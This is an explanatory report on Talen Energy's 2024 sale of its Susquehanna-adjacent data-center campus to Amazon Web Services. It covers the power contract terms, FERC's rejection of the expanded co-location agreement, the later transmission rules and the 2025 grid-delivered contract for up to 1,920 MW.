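# Talen Energy's 2024 sale of the Susquehanna data-center campus to Amazon Web Services

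## What Amazon bought in March 2024, and on what terms

On March 1, 2024, the American power producer Talen Energy sold its Cumulus data-center campus to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, for $650 million. The campus is next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in northeastern Pennsylvania. Talen also signed a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term electricity contract, to supply the campus with up to 960 megawatts (MW) directly from the plant.

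### Background

Talen is an independent power producer. It owns power plants and sells their output in wholesale markets, so its income moves with market prices. Its main subsidiary and 71 companies beneath it filed for bankruptcy protection in May 2022. The group emerged on May 17, 2023, under the control of some of its creditors, who had swapped their claims for ownership, according to Talen Energy's *Annual Report* for 2023.

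Susquehanna is the sixth-largest nuclear plant in the United States. Its two reactors together produce about 2,500 MW, and their operating licenses run to 2042 and 2044. Talen runs the plant and owns 90% of it, or about 2,200 MW. Allegheny Electric Cooperative owns the rest. The plant accounts for about half of the electricity Talen generates. Talen reports the plant's all-in cost as just under $24 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the energy one megawatt delivers in an hour, in its 2024 *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator.

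Most of that output goes to the market run by PJM, which manages the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Pennsylvania, and in Washington, DC. PJM's markets pay a plant mainly for energy, at a price per MWh that changes through the day, and for capacity, a commitment to be available when the grid needs the plant. PJM buys capacity at auction, normally three years ahead, at a price per megawatt per day. Capacity prices vary widely. Talen Energy's *Investor Day* (2024) shows about $49 per megawatt-day in Talen's main region for the year to May 2024 and $270 for the year from June 2025. For a plant that runs constantly, that is a rise from about $2 to about $11 per MWh.

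Since 2024, a federal tax credit has partly protected this income. When a nuclear plant's receipts fall below $43.75 per MWh, the credit replaces 80 cents of each dollar of the shortfall, up to $15 per MWh. The thresholds rise with inflation, and the credit ends after 2032.

Amazon's campus was to take its power behind the meter, meaning that it would connect on the plant's side of the metered point where the plant joins the grid. A large user connected this way is called a co-located load. Its electricity never passes through the grid connection, so the plant has that much less to sell to PJM. Front-of-the-meter supply travels over the utility's lines, with the usual charges for transmission and delivery. In 2025, a contract for up to 1,920 MW replaced the behind-the-meter arrangement. Talen sells the power under that contract, and the local utility, PPL Electric Utilities, delivers it,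 Utility Dive reported.

### From bitcoin mine to Amazon campus

Talen started the campus before its bankruptcy. It formed Cumulus Data in 2020 to invest in projects that combined computing and power generation, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Talen Energy to build 300MW nuclear-powered cryptomining facility and data center*. The campus's first firm customer was Nautilus Cryptomine, a $400 million bitcoin mine at the plant that Talen announced in August 2021 as a joint venture with the mining company TeraWulf. Talen said such projects could prolong the lives of many plants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zero-carbon bitcoin?* (2021).

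A month later, Talen Energy (2021) announced a six-year financing of up to $175 million for shared infrastructure from Orion Energy Partners, an infrastructure investor. Orion took the assets of the campus business as security and received a small ownership stake. Talen then planned to use 475 MW for data centers and 300 MW for coin mining, with the first building of each kind ready in the second half of 2022. AI was third in its list of prospective clients, which ran from "hyperscale" (the very large cloud companies) to blockchain.

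Talen hired an engineering firm, GSE Solutions, to design the changes needed to run new transmission lines from the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear-powered data campus makes progress*. Cumulus then finished one data-center shell, a building with a power supply but no computers, and had two more of 48 MW each in development. Cumulus's chief executive, Alex Hernandez, expected a first tenant within the year, according to World Nuclear News' *First nuclear-powered data centre at Susquehanna completed*. None seems to have moved in, since the permit to fit out the existing shell dates from June 2024, three months after Amazon bought it.

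The creditors who took over Talen in 2023 inherited a campus with substations, a shell and a bitcoin mine. On the day of the announcement, the new chief executive, Mark McFarland, told investors, "We would not have built a spec datacenter campus," meaning a speculative one, built before there is a customer. But the assets existed, he said, and the job was to get value out of them. Good (2024) reported his remarks for S&P Global.

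The sale excluded the Nautilus bitcoin mine, in which Talen kept its 75% share. TeraWulf, which owned the other quarter, had a contract for power at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $20 per MWh, until June 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Terawulf Sells Stakes in Bitcoin Mine for AI Expansion* (2024). That price is below Talen's own figure for the plant's running costs. In October 2024 Talen bought TeraWulf's share for $85 million in cash plus mining machines worth about $7 million, and stopped mining. TeraWulf planned to spend the proceeds on a data-center building for AI and other heavy computing at its own site in New York. In 2025 Talen also decided to end the Nautilus lease, which Power Magazine reported as a way to free land and electrical equipment for Amazon.

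### The price, and what it paid for

Talen announced the sale on Monday, March 4, three days after closing it. In its statement, Talen Energy (2024) called the buyer only "a major cloud service provider", but it named Amazon in the slides for that morning's investor call. Amazon had not commented when Data Center Dynamics published *AWS acquires Talen's nuclear data center campus in Pennsylvania* later that week.

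Talen Energy's slides, *Unlocking Value* (2024), are the fullest public account of the deal. Amazon got the land, the power infrastructure, the building shell and the intangible assets. Talen and the press both described the campus as "960-megawatt", but that was the potential capacity of four substations, and 200 MW of it then belonged to Nautilus. Talen expected to have 240 MW ready for data centers during 2024. The rest was still only planned, and according to a footnote, the full campus was subject to approval by the relevant authorities.

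Amazon paid $350 million at closing and put $300 million in escrow, to be released when the project passed certain development milestones. Talen later listed the steps it had cleared: the township changed its zoning to allow data centers in May 2024, the building permit for the shell followed in June, and the master site plan was approved in July. Talen received the $300 million on August 23 and announced it the following Monday (Talen Energy, 2024).

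### The power contract

Amazon committed to buy power in steps of 120 MW, one a year, with the right to move faster. The first step was due in mid-2025 and the second in mid-2026. Eight steps would total 960 MW, about 38% of the plant's capacity and about 43% of Talen's share of it. At one step a year, that would take until 2032.

Amazon did not have to take the full 960 MW. It had a one-time option to cap its commitments at 480 MW, so the firm part of the deal was four steps, or 19% of the plant. News reports of a 960 MW sale were describing the maximum.

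The price of each step was fixed for ten years. After that, it would become the current price in PJM's energy and capacity markets plus a fixed margin. In Talen's March slides, each step "reprices" after ten years, but in its annual report, Amazon has the option to renew each step. If the annual report is more exact, Amazon could have dropped its first 120 MW around 2035.

The whole contract had an initial term of 18 years. Counted from 2024, the term ends in 2042, when the first reactor's license expires and the fixed price on the eighth step would run out. Amazon could extend the contract twice, by ten years each time, if the reactors' licenses were renewed.

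Talen's Cole Muller told investors that the 2025 contract copied the protections of the first one. Under those protections, if Amazon fell short of its minimum commitment, it would owe Talen a payment based on the gap between the contract price and the market price, up to a cap of undisclosed size. This protects Talen if Amazon builds slowly while power prices are low. It matters little when prices are high, because Talen could sell the unused power in the market for as much or more.

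Under a separate agreement, Amazon would pay Talen extra in connection with carbon-free energy that Susquehanna sold to the grid rather than to the campus. The company has not disclosed the rate or the volume. Talen raised its 2024 earnings forecast partly because of the AWS agreements (Talen Energy, 2024), and the slides show a gain of $15 million for that year. Because Talen did not expect to sell power to the campus until 2025, the carbon-free payments are the obvious source of that gain.

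Talen did not publish the most important number, the fixed price per MWh, in the slides or the annual report. It instead published illustrative estimates of how much the deal would add to its yearly earnings (before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), compared with selling the same power at a reference price. It warned that "confidential contractual provisions" could move these estimates in either direction. Until 2032, the reference price is the level at which the tax credit runs out, and for later years it is an assumed market price.

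| Year | Supply at year end, if Amazon caps at 480 MW | Supply at year end, if it goes on to 960 MW | Reference price per MWh | Extra earnings, capped | Extra earnings, uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | none | none | $44 | $15 million | $15 million |
| 2025 | 120 MW | 120 MW | $45 | $35 million | $35 million |
| 2026 | 240 MW | 240 MW | $45 | $80 million | $80 million |
| 2028 | 480 MW | 480 MW | $46 | $140 million | $140 million |
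| 2031 | 480 MW | 840 MW | $51 | $150 million | $215 million |
| 2034–2042 (average) | 480 MW | 960 MW | $54 | $135 million | $255 million |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the price. A campus drawing 480 MW around the clock uses about 4.2 million MWh a year, so the $140 million for 2028 comes to $33 per MWh. Adding the $46 reference makes $79. The same calculation for 2031, with 840 MW, gives $80. Amazon's total payments were therefore probably about $80 per MWh used. That includes the carbon-free payments, so the power alone presumably cost less. If a step began in the middle of the year, however, the campus would use fewer MWh that year and the price of each would be higher. The estimate is only a guide to the general level, which is well above the tax-credit floor and about four times what TeraWulf had been paying.

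### Where the $650 million went

Talen kept $361 million, a little over half of the proceeds. It used $186 million to pay off Orion's loan with interest. It set aside $65 million for taxes, fees and other costs, and $38 million to buy out or pay minority owners of the campus business, chiefly Orion.

Paying off Orion also ended the loan's claim on Talen's earnings from the Nautilus mine, which could then go to the parent company.

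Talen told investors that the sale returned more than 2.5 times what it had put into Cumulus Data, but it did not show the calculation, so outsiders cannot check the figure. In its 2024 accounts, Talen booked a gain of $324 million, which implies that the book value of the assets plus the costs of selling them came to roughly $326 million, or half the price. The two figures need not conflict, because the bankruptcy had forced Talen to revalue its assets in 2023.

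Talen pooled the $361 million with other funds for investment and shareholder returns, which in practice meant stock buybacks. By the end of 2024 it had spent $1.95 billion repurchasing about 22% of its shares. The proceeds from the campus could have covered less than a fifth of that. Talen also had $785 million from the sale of its Texas plants and borrowed another $850 million for the buybacks.

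### Why each side wanted it

The deal appealed to Talen, one year out of bankruptcy, because it offered a steady price from a buyer the company could rely on to pay. Terry Nutt, Talen's chief financial officer, said on the March 4 call that AWS had an investment-grade credit rating and that the contract locked in prices above the tax-credit floor. The tax credit ends after 2032, and the fixed prices on the later steps would run well beyond that.

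Because the Amazon contract has a fixed price, its advantage over selling at market prices shrinks when those prices rise, as they soon did. Talen's estimates compare the contract with the tax-credit floor, which is a fair comparison only while market prices are below the floor. By September 2024 Talen expected to collect $190 million in credits for that year and nothing in 2025 or 2026, because it thought market revenue would be too high to qualify. By Talen's rule of thumb, each dollar per MWh above the reference price cuts the annual benefit by about $1 million for every 120 MW. The rise in capacity prices since the sale was worth about $9 per MWh. If that increase lasted and the market was already at the floor, it would remove about $36 million of the $140 million benefit that Talen had shown for 2028. On those numbers the deal would still be good for Talen, but less so than its slides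 suggested.

Amazon's reasons are harder to document, since most of the record comes from the selling side. Talen's list of what large cloud companies look for starts with fast access to space and power, followed by room for AI customers of a gigawatt or more, low-carbon electricity at all hours, fiber, and water. On its November 2024 investor call (*TLN Q3 2024 Earnings Call*, 2024), Talen added that direct connection avoids expensive new transmission. A case study of Talen by the bank Citizens stresses big technology companies' public climate pledges. All of these reasons are plausible, and the speed argument fits the state of the site, where the substations were in place with 240 MW nearly ready and Amazon could start fitting out a building within months.

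The terms let Amazon speed up the purchases, cap them, and extend the contract twice. Talen had no matching right to stop at 480 MW. Amazon evidently wanted the site and the option on a lot of power, without having to decide in 2024 how much it would use. But it took one large risk on the purchase itself. The escrow milestones that Talen listed all concerned local planning, so Amazon had paid the full $650 million by late August, when Talen's agreement with PJM and PPL still limited direct supply to 300 MW.

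## The dispute over supplying more than 300 megawatts directly from the plant

The 300 MW limit came from Susquehanna's interconnection service agreement (ISA), the contract between the plant's owner, PJM and the local utility PPL that sets the terms of the plant's grid connection. Talen could promise Amazon 960 MW, but it could not deliver more than 300 MW until the parties amended the ISA and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, approved the change. PJM asked FERC in June 2024 to raise the limit to 480 MW. FERC refused that November, and again in April 2025.

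### Why the sale needed FERC's approval

Since 2003, FERC has made grid operators use a standard interconnection service agreement (ISA), partly so that they cannot favor one plant over another. An operator that wants special terms for a plant must file and justify each one. According to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024), the fullest record of the dispute, the operator must show that the terms are necessary because of "specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues, or other unique factors".

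Talen needed special terms for Susquehanna because it wanted to put data centers on the plant's side of the meter. In February 2023, PJM filed an interconnection service agreement that let the plant supply up to 150 MW behind the meter at each of its two reactors. Nobody objected, and FERC staff accepted it by letter the next month, without a commissioners' vote. In exchange, Talen had to give up a matching part of the plant's right to sell capacity to PJM, so that it could not sell the same megawatts twice. A second uncontested amendment, in effect from April 2024, cut that right by 148 MW at one reactor.

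PJM had studied the larger request behind the June 2024 amendment and concluded that the plant could send 480 MW to the campus without a material effect on the grid. Above 480 MW, the grid would fail PJM's tests of whether it can carry power from plants to customers, and would need upgrades first. The amendment recorded that Susquehanna eventually aimed to supply 960 MW but would wait until those problems were solved. Full approval by FERC would therefore have secured only half of the 960 MW, though it would have covered the 480 MW at which Amazon could cap its purchases.

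PJM also added new rules for the campus, and these drew most of the criticism. Under one, the campus did not count as "network load", meaning demand that is registered for ordinary grid service and charged a share of transmission costs.

### The $140 million

Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), two utility groups that own transmission lines elsewhere in PJM, filed the protest. They feared that many other plants would copy the arrangement. PJM's tariff, its rulebook of prices and terms, offered two kinds of transmission service, network and point-to-point, and the campus would buy neither. The campus would therefore pay nothing toward the lines, although Exelon and AEP believed it relied on them.

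PJM replied that the phrase about network load stated a fact, since nobody had registered the campus as network load. It added that FERC's precedents let a customer keep an entire load off the network and serve it from a generator behind the meter. Constellation and Vistra, which own nuclear plants in PJM and stood to gain from similar deals, argued that the campus had nothing to pay for because the grid would supply nothing to it. They also argued that selling power to the campus was a retail matter for Pennsylvania, outside FERC's authority.

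Exelon and AEP put the cost to other customers at up to $140 million a year. Their experts assumed a 480 MW campus running at 98% of its maximum and applied the rate that PPL charges large customers, which includes transmission, distribution, taxes and some services that PPL buys through PJM. Such a campus would use about 4.1 million MWh a year, so the upper figure works out to about $34 per MWh. If Amazon had to pay that on top of the roughly $80 per MWh it was probably paying Talen, its power would cost over 40% more.

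According to FERC, Susquehanna replied that the alleged cost shift was just the revenue PPL would earn if the campus were its customer. Susquehanna argued that PPL had built nothing to serve the campus and had no such costs in its rates, so there were no costs to shift to anyone and PPL was, at most, missing out on some revenue.

The two sides used different baselines to judge whether the arrangement shifted costs to other customers. PJM divides transmission costs among customers according to their use at the annual peak. Suppose a region's transmission lines cost $100 million a year and its customers use 1,000 MW at the peak. If a new 100 MW data center joins the network, it pays about $9 million and the other customers' share falls to about $91 million. If it connects behind a plant's meter instead, the other customers still pay $100 million. Exelon and AEP called the $9 million difference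 a cost shift because they compared this outcome with the data center joining the network. Susquehanna compared it with what customers paid before the data center existed and found no change.

Whether direct supply would leave PPL's customers worse off depends on what Amazon would have done without it. They would lose nothing if Amazon would otherwise have built in another region, but they would miss out on a saving if it would otherwise have connected to PPL's lines and paid to use them. Nobody could prove either in 2024, but Amazon's agreement a year later to take the power over the grid supports Exelon and AEP's view that customers stood to lose that saving.

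Their $140 million estimate still looks too high for the change FERC had to decide on, because it covers all 480 MW and the existing ISA already allowed 300 MW. The additional 180 MW accounts for about $53 million. PPL, whose customers would supposedly bear the cost, also told FERC that the calculation overstated the effect on them. PPL was a party to the amendment and wanted the new safety terms in it, but it would also have collected the $140 million.

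### How isolated the campus was

Susquehanna's case for paying nothing was that the campus would not use the grid. Exelon and AEP disputed this on two grounds. The first was that a campus can rely on the grid without drawing energy from it. A data center's demand varies while a nuclear plant normally runs at a steady level, so other plants have to make up the difference. The grid also holds reserves, supports voltage and keeps plants ready to restart the system after a blackout. Susquehanna itself cannot run without power from the grid. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent Market Monitor, called a fully isolated campus at a nuclear plant an "illusion".

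Constellation answered that if anyone used these services, it was the plant, not the campus, and that FERC had long chosen not to charge plants for them. Its experts said a fully isolated load needs none of these services.

PJM's own statements did not help its filing. In its written response to FERC's questions, PJM left open whether the campus would use such services. Later that month, at a hearing in Maryland, it said that co-located load under any configuration "benefits from the use of the transmission system and ancillary services". Exelon and AEP quoted that statement to FERC.

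Their other objection concerned what happens when a reactor stops. The 2023 ISA already required equipment to keep power from flowing from PPL's lines to the campus. But in November 2023, eight months after FERC's staff accepted that ISA, one of the reactors had an unplanned outage, and the co-located facility, presumably the Nautilus bitcoin mine, drew power from the grid for several hours. Susquehanna admitted this in an October 2024 filing and explained that the facility should have switched to the other reactor.

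Susquehanna paid the applicable charges for the power and services. It also changed the configuration, installed more equipment and agreed on further protective measures with PPL. If the plant loses output, redundant signals now open a breaker that disconnects the campus from the grid.

A breaker is ordinary technology, and Susquehanna's fix may well work. But isolation had already failed once, even though a contract required it. The breaker also addresses only an outage. During normal operation the campus is synchronized with the grid, so the breaker doesn't change the argument about reserves and voltage.

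Under the back-up plan, the second reactor could switch to the campus during an outage. But Susquehanna had sold capacity from that reactor to PJM, so other customers could lose power they had already paid for. To address this, the amendment would have banned automatic switching. Susquehanna would have needed PJM's permission each time and, in some conditions, would first have had to buy replacement capacity.

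PPL wanted FERC to accept the amendment because rejection would leave the existing ISA, with its looser rules, in place for the first 300 MW. Under that agreement, PPL warned, if a reactor tripped, a large load that PPL and PJM had never seen could appear on their system without notice.

### Prices and emissions if other plants followed

The Market Monitor also considered what would happen if many nuclear plants sold power to data centers next door. Nuclear plants cost little to run, so PJM uses their power before that of most other plants. PJM would then have to call on more expensive plants, many of which burn fuel, and energy prices and emissions would rise. Capacity prices would rise too, because less capacity would be on offer. Flows on the lines would also change, since much of the grid exists to carry nuclear power to customers. The Monitor gave no estimate for 480 MW, but it said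 the effect would be "extreme" if all the nuclear plants in PJM made such sales.

Susquehanna's economists, Schatzki and Cavicchi, had a good answer to much of this. If the data center is going to exist anyway, the market price will be the same whether it takes 480 MW directly from a plant or from the grid, because either way the other plants have to produce 480 MW more for everyone else. The same reasoning applies to emissions.

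Direct supply's effect on prices and emissions depends on whether the data centers would have come to PJM anyway. One of its main attractions was speed. To the extent that it brings data centers into PJM sooner, or attracts some that would have gone elsewhere, it raises prices and emissions. Otherwise, the Monitor's complaint is about adding large new users faster than new power plants, and sending Amazon's power over PPL's lines would not solve that.

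### What FERC decided

On November 1, 2024, FERC rejected the amendment without settling any of these arguments. Commissioners Mark Christie and Lindsay See voted to reject it, and the chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented. The other two commissioners did not take part.

FERC's majority ruled on the narrow ground that PJM had not shown the special terms were necessary for anything unique to Susquehanna. PJM had defended the terms as a response to circumstances specific to the plant, but several closely followed a guidance document on co-located load that PJM had published for its whole region in April 2024. Other companies also wanted similar arrangements.

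The majority identified six provisions that failed the test. They concerned the back-up reactor, coordination during outages, the status of the campus's demand and any later changes to the site. The increase from 300 to 480 MW was not one of the six, but FERC blocked it by rejecting the whole amendment. FERC acknowledged that the filing left "multiple important questions unresolved" and declined to address them.

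The existing interconnection service agreement stayed in force, so Susquehanna could keep supplying up to 300 MW directly. With the bitcoin mine closing, that was enough for the first two of Amazon's 120 MW steps. At one step a year, Amazon would not have reached the limit until 2027. FERC did not ban co-location, and PJM could refile with a better justification.

In a separate concurrence, Christie wrote that the arrangement might be acceptable but that PJM had not proved it on this record. He worried that approval would have set a precedent for similar deals, with "huge ramifications" for reliability and consumers' costs.

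Phillips thought the exception for unique cases was meant for just such a first-of-its-kind arrangement. He would have accepted the amendment and required PJM to report regularly on how it worked while FERC and PJM prepared general rules. He pointed out that in rejecting the amendment, FERC also rejected protections that PPL considered good for reliability. He also argued that American leadership in AI was a matter of national security and required enormous investment in data centers, and that the order put "unnecessary roadblocks" in their way.

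Phillips's argument about the protections was well supported, but his national-security argument was weaker. The majority replied that he gave no details of how the order would harm security, and it is hard to see how a dispute over 180 MW, most of which Amazon did not yet need, could have done so.

### The rehearing and the appeal

PJM did not ask FERC to reconsider the rejection, but Susquehanna did. In March 2025, while that request was pending, PJM withdrew the guidance document that the rejection had depended on. FERC still upheld its decision on April 10, 2025, with the same three commissioners voting the same way, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Sustains Order Rejecting Expanded Susquehanna Co-located Load Arrangement* (2025). However, FERC clarified that other companies could still file special ISAs for co-located data centers, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Again Rejects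 Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2025).

Susquehanna took the case to the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit. In August 2025 it argued that FERC had misapplied its own test, according to Bloomberg Tax's *FERC Arbitrarily Rejected Amazon Nuclear Energy Deal, Court Told* (2025). Susquehanna held that special terms only had to be necessary for the connection in question. FERC argued in its *Brief of Respondent Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025) that they also had to be unique. It read the word "other" in "other unique factors" as making uniqueness a condition for reliability concerns and legal issues too. On the withdrawn guidance, FERC argued that Susquehanna should have asked it to reopen the record.

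FERC's lawyers also asked the court to dismiss the case without ruling on any of this. Talen and Amazon had agreed in June 2025 to give up direct supply from spring 2026, so a victory would change nothing for them. The court does not appear to have published a decision. Talen does not mention the appeal among the legal matters in *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of its 2025 accounts.

### The rules since then

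FERC had meanwhile begun to write the general rules that it lacked in 2024. In February 2025 it ordered PJM and its transmission owners to explain why their tariff was lawful without clear terms for co-located load, or else to suggest changes, as set out in FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025). That December it found the tariff unjust and unreasonable on this point and told PJM to offer customers a choice of transmission services:

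- **Network service**, the ordinary kind, with a new interim version that PJM can interrupt until the necessary grid upgrades are complete.
- **Firm contract demand**, under which a customer reserves a fixed amount of guaranteed supply from the grid and depends on the plant for the rest.
- **Non-firm contract demand**, under which the customer draws on the grid only when there is room.

Exelon and AEP won the main point, since a co-located campus can no longer count as a load with no transmission service. They had also wanted the whole load to count as network load, but plant owners benefit because a campus that needs little from the grid can reserve little transmission service. FERC presented the decision as favorable to direct connection where it lowers the grid's costs, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*.

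FERC also ordered PJM to change the rules that let customers subtract the output of a behind-the-meter generator from the demand used to calculate their grid charges. The order included a transition for customers who already did so.

Putting this into practice has been slow. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (June 2026) accepted part of PJM's first compliance filing and rejected part. It settled some of the rates and terms for the new services and gave PJM and the transmission owners 60 days to file revisions.

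Large users that connect to the grid in the ordinary way raise many of the same questions, and in October 2025 the US Department of Energy directed FERC to consider rules for them. FERC let the grid operators act first. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators did not fix the problems it had identified (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

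PJM's own plan addressed a concern similar to the Market Monitor's earlier one about new demand without new supply. PJM wanted to be able to cut off large users that had not brought matching new generation. Amazon's campus is an example of such a user, because its power comes from reactors that had been running for decades. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed to study requests from large users and new plants together in a one-year review (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

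## The 2025 contract that moved the supply onto the grid

On June 11, 2025, two months after FERC's second refusal and before FERC issued its new rules, Talen Energy (2025) announced a new power purchase agreement with Amazon for up to 1,920 MW, twice the original maximum. The contract runs through 2042, with options to extend, and Talen expects to reach the full volume by 2032. Amazon can use the power at the campus beside Susquehanna and at its other data centers in Pennsylvania.

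Supply is due to reach 840 to 1,200 MW by 2029 and 1,680 to 1,920 MW by 2032, depending on how fast Amazon builds, according to Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*. At the old pace of 120 MW a year, Amazon would have reached 600 MW by the end of 2029. Amazon also gave up its option to stop at 480 MW. Its minimum commitment now rises in stages to the full amount in 2032, four times the old minimum.

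The full 1,920 MW is about 87% of Talen's share of the plant. If Amazon used all of it around the clock, it would take 16.8 million MWh a year. Talen shuts down one reactor each spring to refuel. Without those outages, its share could produce about 19 million MWh a year. In a year with a six-week outage like the one in 2026, Talen would have about 18 million MWh to sell, and Amazon could take more than nine-tenths of that.

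### How the power reaches Amazon

The new arrangement has three steps:

1. Susquehanna sends its output to the grid, and PJM pays the market price for it.
2. Talen acts as Amazon's retail supplier, the company that sells electricity to the final customer. It buys what Amazon's data centers use from PJM and charges Amazon the contract price.
3. PPL delivers the power to the campus and collects the transmission and distribution charges.

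Talen still gets a fixed price this way. Suppose the market price is $50 per MWh and the contract price is $75. PJM pays Susquehanna $50 for a megawatt-hour, Talen pays PJM $50 for the one Amazon uses, and Amazon pays Talen $75. If the market price doubles, both PJM payments double and Talen still ends up with $75.

That example assumes the same market price at the plant and at the data center, but PJM's prices differ by location. In the second quarter of 2026, the average daytime price was about $37 in PPL's area and $66 at PJM's Western Hub, a widely used benchmark, according to Talen Energy's *Form 10-Q* (2026). If Amazon uses its power where prices are higher than at Susquehanna, either Talen or Amazon has to pay the difference, but the announced terms don't specify which.

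| | 2024 arrangement | 2025 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum volume | 960 MW, with an option for Amazon to stop at 480 MW | 1,920 MW, without that option |
| Route | Directly from the plant to the campus | Over the grid, to the campus and other Amazon sites in Pennsylvania |
| Grid charges | None for transmission | Amazon pays transmission and distribution charges |
| Backup when a reactor stops | The other reactor, within limits; otherwise the campus loses its supply from the plant | The grid, with Talen's other plants covering the contract |
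| FERC approval | Necessary above 300 MW | No special amendment to the plant's grid agreement |

Talen's McFarland said the grid charges removed the risk of shifting costs to other customers. PPL's president, Christine Martin, said connecting large users also lowers the transmission part of everyone's bill. That follows from how PJM divides transmission costs, as long as PPL does not spend too much on new lines for Amazon.

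The charges could be a large expense for Amazon, adding about $34 to each MWh on Exelon and AEP's upper estimate from the FERC dispute. Amazon presumably thought that was worth paying to get twice the power, at any of its Pennsylvania sites, without waiting for another FERC decision. Talen's Cole Muller emphasized speed, because Amazon could build several campuses in parallel and supply them all under one contract.

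Amazon also gets better backup. The grid can keep its data centers running when a reactor stops, and Talen can meet the contract from its other plants, most of which burn fossil fuels. McFarland told investors that using those plants was not the intent of the contract, and that the carbon-free part still had to come from Susquehanna.

Once Amazon takes the full volume, Talen's nuclear output will fall short each spring while one reactor is down. Talen's share of the other reactor is about 1,100 MW, so about 800 MW of Amazon's supply would have to come from elsewhere. Over six weeks that is about 800,000 MWh, or 5% of Amazon's yearly supply. Talen could still produce enough nuclear power over a year to match Amazon's use, but not in every hour.

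### What the $18 billion covers

Talen's announcement did not include a price. On that morning's investor call, McFarland described the contract as having an $18 billion "notional value" over 17 years. A notional value is normally the planned volume multiplied by the contract price. Amazon has not guaranteed that it will pay that much, because the payments it would owe for falling short of its minimums are capped. The contract covers energy, capacity and a smaller carbon-free component. PPL's charges are additional.

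If Amazon took 1,920 MW constantly for 17 years, it would use about 286 million MWh, and $18 billion would work out to $63 per MWh. The real average must be higher because deliveries start small. If they rise steadily from nothing in mid-2025 to the full volume at the start of 2032 and stay there through 2042, Amazon would use about 240 million MWh, at an average of $75 per MWh. If it reached the full volume a year later, the average would be about $78.

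Those are averages over a price that changes. According to Power Magazine, the price rises by 2% a year from 2028, and Talen expects up to $1.4 billion a year in revenue at full volume, which is $83 per MWh. There are two ways to read that figure:

- **$1.4 billion is the revenue near the end of the contract.** The steady build-up described above then gives a price of about $64 at the start, $70 in 2032 and $85 in 2042. This fits the $18 billion total.
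- **$1.4 billion is the revenue in the first full year.** The starting price would then be about $75, but the same build-up would bring in more than $21 billion by 2042. The $18 billion would have to assume slower deliveries or leave something out.

The first reading is more likely, because it fits both of Talen's numbers. It puts the 2028 price at about $65, well below the roughly $79 that the 2024 contract implied for that year. A discount would make sense, since Amazon doubled its order and now has to pay PPL as well. The second reading puts the 2028 price at about $77, which would give Amazon almost no discount.

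Market prices have risen since the contract was signed. At the end of June 2026, power for the second half of the year was trading at $71 per MWh at the Western Hub, up from about $50 a year earlier. PJM's capacity price added another $14 per MWh, for a total of about $85, probably more than Amazon was paying. But the spring price in PPL's area, plus capacity, comes to only about $51. Although prices in a mild quarter understate the yearly average, the local price is the better guide to what Susquehanna could earn without Amazon. Talen therefore probably did not sell the power as cheaply as the Western Hub price suggests.

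### Amazon's $20 billion and the campus

The day before Talen's announcement, Amazon said it would invest at least $20 billion in Pennsylvania to expand its AI infrastructure. This money is for Amazon's own data centers and is separate from what it will pay Talen for power. The first sites are in Salem Township, where Susquehanna is, and Falls Township, in the southeast of the state. Amazon expects the investment to create 1,250 high-skilled jobs.

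On its second-quarter 2025 earnings call, Talen said work with Amazon was advancing "as the campus construction ramps up", according to a Fintool (2025) transcript. Its August 2026 results announcement gave no update on the campus, so it is hard to know how many buildings are finished or running. The announcement did mention about 4,000 MW of land and data-center contracts that Talen might develop (Talen Energy, 2026), but that figure does not measure Amazon's current power use.

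### Power delivered so far

Talen planned to move the campus from direct supply to the grid in spring 2026, while one reactor was down for refueling and PPL's lines could be reconfigured. The refueling outage began on March 23 and ended roughly on schedule on May 4. Talen Energy's *Form 8-K* (2026), which reported quarterly results the next day, does not mention the transmission work or the switch, and neither does the August results announcement, so the switch remains unconfirmed. If it was delayed, the 300 MW limit on direct supply still applies.

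Talen's accounts give a rough idea of how much power Amazon takes. Talen received $31 million from bilateral contracts and other physical electricity sales in the second quarter of 2026, up from $14 million a year earlier. It did not break out Amazon's share. If all of that came from Amazon at $65 to $80 per MWh, Amazon would have bought an average of about 180 to 220 MW.

That would be about a tenth of the contract's maximum. It is also close to the original schedule, under which Amazon was to take 120 MW from mid-2025 and 240 MW from mid-2026. The estimate could be too high or too low, since other customers may account for some of the revenue and Talen may record some of Amazon's payments elsewhere, for example under capacity. But it is very unlikely that Amazon was taking anything near 1,920 MW in mid-2026, and the contract did not require it to.

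Talen can count on much of the income anyway. In November 2026 it sold 750 MW of capacity from a different plant for seven years. That deal and the Amazon contract brought the contracted share of its gross margin to 40% through 2036, according to Talen Energy's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026).

### New reactors and more output from the old ones

Under the 2025 contract, Talen sells Amazon power from reactors that have been running since the 1980s. The companies also agreed to explore adding to the supply with small modular reactors, which are smaller than conventional ones and largely built in factories, and with uprates, which increase an existing reactor's maximum output.

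Earlier in 2025, Amazon joined other large energy users in a pledge to support at least tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. But the agreement with Talen does not commit either company to build anything. McFarland told investors that small reactors belonged in "years 11 through 15", roughly the second half of the 2030s, and that Talen was not making a capital commitment. He expected gas plants to meet demand before then.

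Talen expects capital spending at Susquehanna, excluding fuel, of $53 million in 2026 and $46 million in 2027. That is far too little to build a reactor and would not pay for much of an uprate. Talen did not mention either project in its August 2026 results.

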